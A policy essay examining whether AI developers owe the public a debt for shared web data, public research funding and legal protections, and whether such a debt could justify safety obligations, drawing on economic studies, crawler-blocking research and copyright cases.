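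Still, general taxes may not cover an unusually large benefit. The main federal tax on American companies takes 21% of profits, however much a company has used public goods. A bakery with a profit of $100,000 owes $21,000. A developer that takes in $20 billion and spends $30 billion owes nothing that year, and can use the loss to reduce its tax later. Such a loss is plausible, since Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both appeared to struggle to make a profit.

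The same is true of any start-up that loses money, though, and the obvious remedy is to change the tax. When governments charge heavy users more, they often do so to cover a cost those users impose. Heavy lorries pay extra because they wear out the road, whereas reading a scientific paper doesn't wear it out. The tax objection therefore holds for benefits that were open to everyone, but it is much weaker where the state has given particular companies something the bakery can't have, such as immunity from certain lawsuits.

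President Trump has made a more practical objection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports his argument that AI companies can't pay for everything they train their models on, because they would have to negotiate thousands of contracts, and that trying to do so would give China the lead. This counts against paying writers for each use, but not against a duty to test models, which requires no contract with any writer. Without prices for the writing, however, it is hard to say how much testing would make up for what the company took.

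### How much innovators keep

Critics also argue that the public has already received its return. They often cite *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, which estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Cafe Hayek (2018), a free-market economics blog, puts the public's share at about 98%. An earlier comment from the same blog, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004), describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. On those figures, the public would owe any debt to the innovators.

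Schumpeterian profits are the profits a company makes from innovation beyond an ordinary return on its investment. In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit until competitors catch up and prices fall. Using data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving, and he judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year.

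Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year. The innovator makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third, and about $35 in total. The $100 saving continues every year, and customers get nearly all of it. Nordhaus reached 2.2% by comparing the value of these two streams, giving less weight to later years.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that he wanted to know whether rapid progress in computers and the internet was raising the profits of the companies behind it just as rapidly. He was not trying to find out what companies owe. His figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so it may not fit frontier AI. A few companies that are hard to copy might keep far more than 2.2%, while companies facing low-priced rivals might keep less. The figure also leaves out ordinary profits and the inventors' salaries.

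The limit that matters most for the debt is that Nordhaus measured innovation through productivity growth, some of which came from public research. The public therefore paid to create part of the 98%, and companies can't count that part as a gift from them.

Developers can point to more specific contributions. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google DeepMind later gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Millions of people use chatbots for free. Some of this is generous and some is marketing, since free users may become paying ones. Companies have also grown more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it built the training dataset.

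Defenders of the debt can reply that benefits a company didn't intend to give aren't repayment. A shop whose bright window lights the pavement still owes its full taxes. Much of what customers gain in Nordhaus's model comes from competition, which companies would rather avoid.

If only intended benefits count, the developers' supposed debt shrinks along with their repayment, because most people who wrote on the web didn't intend to help AI developers either. Defenders of the debt can instead count only the burdens that people carry under shared rules, as the fair-play argument does. That would include the work of Wikipedia's editors, but it might also include the work of company researchers who publish under the rules of science. The spillover objection doesn't prove that developers have repaid the public, but it does make it hard to show that they still owe a lot.

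### Political control and regulatory capture

Market liberals worry about how governments would use such a debt. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% stake. He thinks officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians than into competing.

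Thierer relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with the interest of the existing companies. President Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board.

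The R Street Institute piece also accuses Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr of threatening broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' remarks about Trump. This example is awkward for the bargain argument because broadcasting is its clearest precedent. An official who can take a benefit away can use that power for purposes unrelated to the original terms.

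Most of Thierer's argument is about ownership and does less to undermine safety rules. He accepts "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations" as better ways to address concerns about AI, though special duties for a few AI companies may not count as generally applicable. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* goes further on behalf of the technology industry, arguing that consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws already provide a framework for AI and that a booming economy is the best dividend the public could get. But those laws don't require a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

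On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Sacks said the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

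Compliance that costs $5 million a year takes up 0.5% of revenue at a company that brings in $1 billion a year, and 50% at one that brings in $10 million.

Sacks has also questioned the companies' motives. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for AI legislation, was "orchestrated". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he leaves safety to the developers. So he seems to accept that they have a responsibility but to dispute whether the law should enforce it.

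People who want regulation share some of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

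A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is justified. The cost argument is more serious, but it depends on a law's details. The revenue test in the three state laws, for example, protects most start-ups. That protection has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

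The objection about regulatory capture is still a warning about how to write the rules. It applies as much to rules based on risk as to rules based on debt, except that a bargain lets companies help set their own terms, which gives them more opportunity to write rules that suit them.

### Debts that a company can pay off

People who want strict safety rules have a different reason to avoid talk of debts. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, July 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving the public a 5% stake. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $50 billion.

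Suppose a company gave the public shares, and the public accepted them as a fair return for everything the company had taken. If the debt were the only reason for the company's safety obligations, those obligations would end when it handed over the shares. The richest developers could most easily settle the debt this way, and they also tend to train the most capable models.

Even if developers repaid their debt in safety work, the amount they owed wouldn't depend on how dangerous their models were. If a developer owed $200 million worth of testing, and the last test it paid for revealed that its model could shut down a power grid, the debt would be settled and would give the developer no reason to fix the model. By the same argument, a company that had made or bought all its training data, and used no other special benefit, wouldn't have had to run the test at all.

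A defender could say that developers keep incurring new debt because they go on using new web pages and new research. Or the public could refuse money and insist on safety work, much as Tosi's railway insists on fares. Either answer might stop a company from buying its way out, but the defender would then have to explain why the public should insist on safety in particular. The natural explanation is that the models are dangerous, so the objection succeeds against anyone who treats the debt as the only ground for safety rules.

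### The state as shareholder and giver of favours

A government that collected the debt in shares might also become a worse regulator. Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, quoted in WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), warns that being both a shareholder and a regulator creates "substantial conflicts of interest". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's aims but argues that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations that hinder the companies.

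NetChoice predicts nearly the opposite, that the government would protect its investment by imposing heavy rules in the name of safety that shut out newcomers. Both could happen, since a government with shares in a few companies would gain from treating them leniently and their rivals strictly.

Governments do sometimes regulate what they profit from. A post on Werd I/O, a technology blog, notes that cigarettes are both taxed and tightly controlled, and that Britain has promoted electric cars despite its revenue from fossil fuels. Sanders also argues that public ownership would make people safer. He says his fund would let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans (Fortune, 2026). The fund would hold voting shares and have seats on company boards, according to the Hoover Institution.

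Those powers might help, but only if officials were willing to use them. Fortune reports that the separate talks about companies voluntarily giving up shares have included the idea of paying dividends to every American household. Voters who received such a payment would have a reason to object when a safety test delayed a profitable model.

A related weakness of the bargain argument is that it encourages governments to hand out more favours. If companies owe safety obligations in return for a benefit, a company facing a new audit requirement can ask what it will get in exchange. Legislators with little money to spend may offer immunity from lawsuits, which would hurt future victims. Cities require restaurants to keep rats out of their kitchens without giving them a tax break in return. A legislature that can require safety tests likewise has little reason to offer companies anything for them.

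### Several reasons for the same duty

Defenders of the reciprocity argument can accept that there are other reasons for safety rules besides the debt. A surgeon must take care because she could kill her patient, because the patient has paid her and because the hospital's rules require it. If she refunded the fee, she would still have to take care. Likewise, a developer that repaid the public would still have duties based on danger.

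This is a good answer to the worry that a company could pay to escape its safety obligations, but it makes the debt less important to the argument. If the danger justifies a test whether or not the company has paid, the debt isn't needed to justify that test. The debt could matter more for general safety research, where the risk argument is weaker, but a government could tax the developers and fund that research itself.

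Arguments from repayment and from safety may also be harder to combine in politics than in philosophy. A politician who has told voters that AI companies have repaid what they owe will find it awkward to demand expensive tests from them a year later. Anyone who wants both repayment and safety would do better to put them in separate laws, so that paying a levy or handing over shares doesn't affect a company's duty to test its models.

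## What developers took from shared online data, and whether it creates a debt

A government would need to know what data AI companies used and who made it before it could charge them for it. Developers now keep most of these details secret, but they disclosed more about earlier models, and researchers can study the public datasets that many models draw on.

The main public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Engineers remove duplicates, menus and poor-quality pages before training a model on it. Filtered versions of the archive made up more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

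*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examines three of these filtered datasets, each drawn from between 16 million and 45 million web domains. News outlets, encyclopedias and social media supply the most text, followed by many smaller sources such as blogs, online shops and organisations' own pages. Some people contributed without writing anything. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) points out that OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to choose pages for an early dataset.

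Anyone could read this material, but only some of its makers had given permission to reuse it. A Wikipedia editor publishes under a licence that lets anyone copy an article, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. A newspaper gives no such permission. Huang and Siddarth count both kinds of work as part of the commons, while Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, count only works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. The newspaper can object to the copying itself, but the editor can object only if the company broke the licence terms, or on some ground other than permission.

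### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of these files and of websites' terms of service to trace how owners' wishes changed between January 2016 and April 2024. They audited the nearly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text and another 10,000 chosen at random.

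In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and among large news sites it reached nearly 45%. The researchers forecast that another 2–4% of the text would be off limits by April 2025.

These figures overstate what any one company lost, because a site counted as closed if it barred even one crawler on the list. In one dataset, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 26% of the text from the largest sources, while sites that barred Meta supplied only 4%.

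*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes later research on popular sites, which found that rules against AI crawlers surged at first and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited the crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did a quarter of the top thousand. Among 3,668 news outlets they also checked, 55% of those that a ratings service judged highly factual barred the crawler, against less than 4% of those it judged least factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise found that reputable news sites blocked more AI crawlers between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites hardly changed.

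Some publishers use robots.txt partly to get paid, so a block doesn't always mean that they want to keep their material out of AI models. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all have licensing agreements under which they admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

Old copies also remain available after a site blocks crawlers. Over 20% of the text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 for one educational dataset came from sites that now block Common Crawl from the same pages. A new developer can still download the old text but can't get the updated pages without ignoring the owners' wishes.

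Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether this had made the remaining text worse. They randomly sampled passages from every release of a large web dataset since 2015 and had a language model score their educational quality. The share of text that scored well rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This is some evidence against decline, but it isn't strong, because a language model might give high marks to fluent text that another model wrote, and a score for educational quality doesn't show whether useful facts are missing.

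### Fewer questions and bigger bills

People might also stop contributing. The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Noroozian and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts in countries where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the others. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected programmers everywhere. If some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT anyway, the true effect was larger.

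In 2024, Gordon Burtch and colleagues also found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there partly to socialize.

It is also unclear how much knowledge the public loses when someone doesn't post a question. If a chatbot repeats an answer that Stack Overflow has had since 2012, the public loses very little. The loss is greater when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat and nobody else can find the solution. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe this happening with coding agents in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*. The programmer explains the task, pastes in error messages and corrects the agent's mistakes, and the company that runs the agent can capture all of it. They worry that contributions that used to enter a common pool now become private property.

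Crawlers impose a more direct cost on whoever hosts the material. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stores popular pages in data centres near its readers and fetches obscure ones from its core data centres, which costs more. People tend to read the same popular pages, while crawlers read everything. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a view by a program used about three and a half times as much of the expensive capacity as a view by a person. The bandwidth people and programs used to download images and video had also grown by 50% since January 2024.

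A Wikipedia editor replied that the foundation was partly to blame, since it had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar trouble at open-source software projects. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that heavy traffic from OpenAI's rogue agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

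Some companies now pay for fast, reliable access to Wikimedia material that anyone may still copy for free. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller firms. It did not list OpenAI or Anthropic. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* notes that the announcement gave no financial details. The agreements help with the foundation's costs, but they don't set a price for what the volunteers wrote.

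### Furendal's argument from a commons

Markus Furendal, a political theorist at Stockholm University, has set out the case that AI companies owe the public for this material. The argument in Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, runs as follows:

1. AI models would be far less powerful without the data that developers trained them on.
2. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so paying individuals for their share can't capture its value.
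3. It makes more sense to treat the data as a commons, a collective resource that includes what earlier generations left behind.
4. AI companies are enclosing this commons, which means turning shared property into private property.
5. People who enclose a commons owe compensation to those who shared it.
6. Therefore AI companies should share the benefits of their technology widely.

The second step has exceptions. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist who posted his pictures online with detailed descriptions, had an outsized influence on early image generators, and a company could license work like his. But a company has no reason to pay most people for their forum posts, because the model would be just as good without any one person's. Adding up what each person could bargain for alone therefore gives a total close to zero, even though the whole collection is enormously valuable and there would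 be no model without it.

Contracts don't solve this either. Programmers had been posting on Stack Overflow since 2008, long before most people had heard of training data. When the company sold AI developers access to users' answers, some users complained. The company pointed to its terms of service, which said that users' posts belonged to it. Furendal thinks the users could reasonably object that they hadn't known what they were giving up.

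For the fifth step he turns to Thomas Paine, who argued in the 1790s that the earth belonged to everyone in common. Paine thought farmers who fenced off land could keep it but owed something to the people they had shut out, so he proposed a cash grant for everyone at the age of 21.

Furendal's version avoids two difficulties with the fair play argument. It rests on common ownership, so he doesn't have to show that people on the web were cooperating under shared rules. Everyone inherits the commons, so a farmer who never wrote anything online has the same claim as a novelist.

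The comparison with land is weakest at the third step. Paine could say that land belonged to everyone because nobody had made it, but someone made each page on the web, and the law usually treats its author or publisher as the owner. Furendal can answer that every author draws on a language and culture that nobody owns. That is true, but this argument, like an appeal to roads and courts, would imply that nearly everyone owes a debt.

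Even if all six steps hold, they don't lead to safety obligations. Furendal accepts that they establish a need for fair compensation, which a basic income or a cash grant might satisfy. He doesn't think they show on their own that the public must own AI companies. In a footnote, he mentions the possibility that AI threatens human existence as a separate reason to control access to computing power.

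### The stream and the power station

Furendal considers the objection that copying a web page, unlike fencing a field, shuts nobody out. Economists call data non-rival because copying doesn't use it up. A sceptic could compare data to a stream on which companies build hydroelectric plants. Each company owns the electricity it produces, and the water remains available to anyone who wants to build another plant.

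Furendal replies that companies collected the web at a moment that won't come again, when it was full of good human writing and few owners objected. Since then, AI-generated pages have multiplied, and models trained on the output of other models may get worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. News sites that paid people to write well are losing income. He concludes that we can't expect people to keep enriching the commons as they did until about 2022.

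Part of this reply is about the advantage of starting early. A company that starts today finds more sites closed and has to pay for some of what its rivals took for free. That is a grievance for new competitors, but not obviously for the public. The old pages are still available from Common Crawl, so latecomers mainly lack recent material.

The claim that the commons is shrinking is more serious, but it changes the kind of argument Furendal is making. If a developer trained its chatbot entirely on text it had bought, and programmers used the chatbot and stopped posting on Stack Overflow, the site would decline as fast as if the chatbot had been trained on its posts. A university that trained a model on the same site and never released it would do no damage. The loss comes from the product's effect on contributors' habits, whatever data its developer used. If that creates a duty, it is because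 the company left others to bear the loss, which is the harm argument. The same is true of crawler traffic. Copying Wikipedia's text leaves no less of it for others, but its servers have limited capacity, and a company that overloads them owes the Wikimedia Foundation for the damage even if it never trains a model.

Furendal's prediction also looks too gloomy in one respect. He wrote in August 2024 that leading companies had used up most of the good data and were scrambling for more. Models have improved a lot since then, so a shortage of fresh human writing hasn't stopped the companies that caused it from making better models. If the supply of shared knowledge does shrink, the first people to suffer may be those who can't afford a subscription.

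### Proposals to give something back

Huang and Siddarth worried about this decline in early 2023, before there was much evidence for it. They doubted that copyright or payments to individuals would help, since nobody can trace most web data to a particular owner, and proposed collective remedies instead. One remedy is for AI companies to contribute good data to the commons, including their training sets and records of how people use their models. For example, a company could share a dataset of harmful uses with accurate labels, which other developers could use to make their models safer.

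Huang and Siddarth also proposed consortia, partly funded by AI companies, that would monitor the effects of models, set standards and audit developers. This is the closest that writers on the data commons come to proposing safety obligations. But they justified the consortia mainly by the damage that models could do to public information and democracy. They expected companies to join voluntarily and thought regulation unlikely.

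*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, a public body that would collect material from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Some of the money would go to the people whose work keeps the commons going, much as Canada passes a levy on blank recording media to musicians. The trust could also require developers to accept audits and limit access to their models, mainly to stop the models from flooding the web with poor-quality text.

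Chan and colleagues' plan replaces a debt for past copying with a bargain over future access. It would work only if developers needed the trust, and they can copy the web without it. The researchers therefore suggest checks on what companies train on, new regulation and rewards for taking part. But a government with the power to make the trust the only lawful source of web data could use that power to impose the audits directly.

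Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the best-known open licences, proposed a lighter approach called CC signals in June 2025. Noroozian and colleagues explain the gap it addresses, which is that the licences were designed to spread works widely and can't express a preference about how people use them. Under CC signals, whoever manages a collection of material could ask AI developers for one of four things:

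- credit
- credit and a contribution, in money or in kind, to the people who look after the collection
- credit and a contribution to the wider commons it belongs to
- credit and a commitment to keep the resulting AI system open

This is the most explicit use of reciprocity in the debate about training data. It could supply a stated rule about what users of the data should give in return, which the fair play argument lacked on the web. But it relies mostly on social pressure, and it can't set a rule for copying that happened before it was announced. None of the four requests is for safety work.

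### What copyright cases settle

Many writers, publishers and artists have sued AI developers. The main question in the American cases is whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying of protected work without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a competing legal search tool, which was not a generative model. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled on generative models. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against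 a group of authors because they had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic settled its case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Record companies also settled with some of the AI music firms they had sued. Universal reached a deal with Udio in October 2025, and Warner reached deals with Udio and Suno the following month. The deals included licences for new products.

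In the largest remaining dispute, news organisations including the *New York Times* are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, in September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation asked on 29 October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but objects to the chatbot fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. It wants OpenAI to follow the licences of the sites it copies, which for Wikipedia means giving credit and keeping the material under the same licence.

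Wikipedia is the web's best example of people working together under shared rules, so the requests of its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, are useful evidence of what a fair share might be in its case. The foundation asks developers to credit Wikipedia, to be equally open in return, and to pay if they use its servers heavily. It doesn't claim that training creates a larger debt.

Paying rightsholders settles claims by people who own identifiable works. The Anthropic settlement covered past copying of pirated books whose copyrights had been registered in time, but not blog posts or forum answers. Licensing deals also leave out contributors, because the money usually goes to the publisher or platform. When Stack Overflow licenses its archive, for example, the programmers who wrote the answers may get nothing.

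Courts also can't award payment for everything that makes the collection valuable, because copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, and much of what a model learns about the world is one or the other. Noroozian and colleagues add that the commons has no single owner to receive the money. If the judges who favour fair use prevail, developers will be able to say that they broke no law. Someone could still argue that they owe a moral debt, but would have to explain why fairness requires payment for copying that the law deliberately leaves free.

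### What would show that the commons is shrinking

The evidence so far combines two changes that researchers need to measure separately. Owners are restricting access to existing pages, and people may be writing fewer new ones. Figures on crawler blocking measure only the restrictions, and only roughly, since an owner can block crawlers and then license the same pages. To find out whether people are writing less, researchers would need to count new human contributions across many kinds of site over several years, excluding text written by models.

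Finding a comparison group is getting harder. The Stack Overflow study worked because people in some countries had little access to ChatGPT. Chatbots are now available nearly everywhere, so researchers will have to compare subjects that models handle well with those they handle badly, or sites that search engines summarise with sites they don't. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington paper's finding that the AI summaries Google puts above its search results cut visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Even if the figure is right, it covers only readership, and for the commons it matters more how many of the missing readers would have become editors or donors.

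The best test of harm to the online commons would be whether people can still find public answers to new questions, such as how to fix a fault in software released last month. The commons loses little when routine questions move to chatbots, as long as new problems still get public answers. But if those answers exist only in private chats, the commons is shrinking, even if the total amount of online text keeps growing.

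AI companies hold much of the evidence on how much knowledge now stays inside their products, because they can see what people ask and which solutions work. California's AB 2013 requires them to describe their training data, but not to report this. Regular, anonymised statistics on the new problems users solve with chatbots would help to settle the question.

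## What developers received from public research funding and legal protection

Governments have paid for AI research since the 1950s, and their laws protect what AI companies build. A grant or a statute is easier to trace to a government than the web is to its millions of authors, so public support looks like a firmer basis for a debt. But public support can justify special duties only if frontier developers received something that other firms did not.

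### Public money from the perceptron to the data centre

The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, one of the first machines that learned from examples. The title page of the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) lists the Navy's contract number. The machine learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of its electrical connections. Engineers still train language models by adjusting connections, but they now adjust billions of them in software.

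In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, supported John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. They shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the family of learning programs that includes today's chatbots. NSF names some of the grants but does not give their amounts.

Canada's research council, NSERC, funded Geoffrey Hinton from 1986 to 2017, including long periods when most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets money from Canadian governments and private donors, made him a fellow in 1987. In 2004 it backed a neural network programme that he led for ten years. Early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize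 in Physics*).

Google bought Hinton's start-up in March 2013, a few months after he and two students had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. He told Toronto Life that jobs and funding had been scarce when he worked in Hinton's lab. Canada's federal government committed large sums only after this success, putting C$125 million into a national AI strategy in 2017 and setting aside up to C$443.8 million more in 2021, according to Hemmadi's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (2022).

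Computing in general also had public backers. IBM's staff on an American air-defence contract grew from about 300 at the end of 1953 to more than 7,000 by 1958. The Defense Department's research agency built the forerunner of the internet from 1969. Telephone customers had funded the Bell Labs patents that AT&T gave up in 1956, and those patents led to almost $6 billion worth of later patents outside telecoms, according to Armstrong. From 1988 the Defense Department spent about $100 million a year on SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers.

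Public money also paid for some important datasets. Early neural network researchers tested their programs on handwritten digits that the US standards agency had collected. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on structures that publicly funded scientists had spent decades working out. The text used to train language models has a more mixed history, since a private donor set up Common Crawl, a web archive that many of them were trained on.

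Recent support is much larger, but little of it goes straight to AI developers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, won $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. AI developers would benefit if this made chips cheaper or easier to get, but so would other chip buyers.

Tax breaks for data centres are a more direct benefit. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that its sales-tax exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year. In a state with a 6% sales tax, such an exemption would save a company $300 million on $5 billion of servers, while a supermarket chain would pay tax on the computers in its shops. But banks and film-streaming services use data centres too, and a developer that rents its computers benefits only if the owner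 passes on the saving.

Public computing programmes mostly help people other than frontier developers. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) describes the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an NSF programme, as a way to give university researchers models and computing power that they could not otherwise afford. Frontier developers receive public money mainly as contractors. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, but paying for a service doesn't entitle a customer to safety work unless the contract includes it.

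### How much invention relies on federal research

*Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (Fleming, Greene et al., 2019) linked federal grants to tens of millions of American patents and scientific papers dating back to 1926. It counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it or helped fund it, or if it cited a patent or paper with federal support. By this measure, the share of patents relying on federal research passed 10% in 1975 and 20% in 1997, and reached 28.2% in 2017 (ITIF, 2020). In chemistry and metallurgy, it was almost 60% (UConn Today, *Government-funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation*).

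A patent needs only one citation to count toward the 28.2%. An inventor may cite a federally funded paper because the invention would have been impossible without it, or merely to describe earlier work in the field. The count also misses help that leaves no citation, such as a grant that paid for an engineer's doctorate. It shows that private inventors draw widely on public science, but not how much any of them owes to it.

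A stricter count, which includes only patents that the federal government directly helped to fund, gives a much smaller number. *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (Abdulla and Corrigan, 2023) found that these made up 11% of American AI patents in 1989 but less than 3% in 2020, barely above the roughly 2% for all patents. Abdulla and Corrigan suggest that AI may have needed less public money once it became profitable.

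Patents are a poor guide to who funded AI research, however, because researchers publish many of the main ideas without patenting them and companies keep others secret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) instead covers papers at leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, and public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. The 10% figure understates the companies' contribution, since their employees write many papers without an outside grant.

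The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants more federal spending on AI, cites a 2020 study to attribute 82% of the AI algorithms in use to federally funded institutions and 18% to the private sector. The 82% is not a reliable measure of the government's share of modern AI, because universities that receive federal grants also do work that no federal grant pays for, and the study seems to have covered computing algorithms in general. *Building the algorithm commons* (Thompson, Ge and Sherry, 2017) traced the algorithms that businesses rely on and credited large private laboratories such as IBM's alongside universities.

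### What companies paid for themselves

Google researchers invented the transformer, and companies now do most of the expensive work. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, roughly what all US federal agencies together planned to spend on AI in 2021. Companies have also given smaller sums to universities. Google said it had donated a total of C$4.5 million to Montreal's AI institute.

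Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that knowledge from universities is often not in a form that companies can readily use. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) later found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that university science affects research at established firms only when it reaches them as an invention or through someone with a PhD.

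Public grants often help pay for doctoral training, and trained researchers may be the largest benefit that frontier developers still get from public research. Brookings reports that industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and has also recruited many more professors. But companies compete for these researchers and pay them very well. If a scientist's training is worth an extra $1 million a year to her employer and raises her salary by $1 million, she receives the benefit rather than her employer. The public could recover some of it through income tax.

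### Public risk and private reward

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments take many of the biggest risks in innovation while private firms keep most of the rewards. She points out that public agencies funded the internet, GPS and other technologies used in the iPhone. She also compares two companies backed by the US Energy Department, which guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar panel maker Solyndra and lent $465 million to the car maker Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers bore the loss. Tesla repaid its loan with interest in 2013, and the later rise in its value went to its shareholders.

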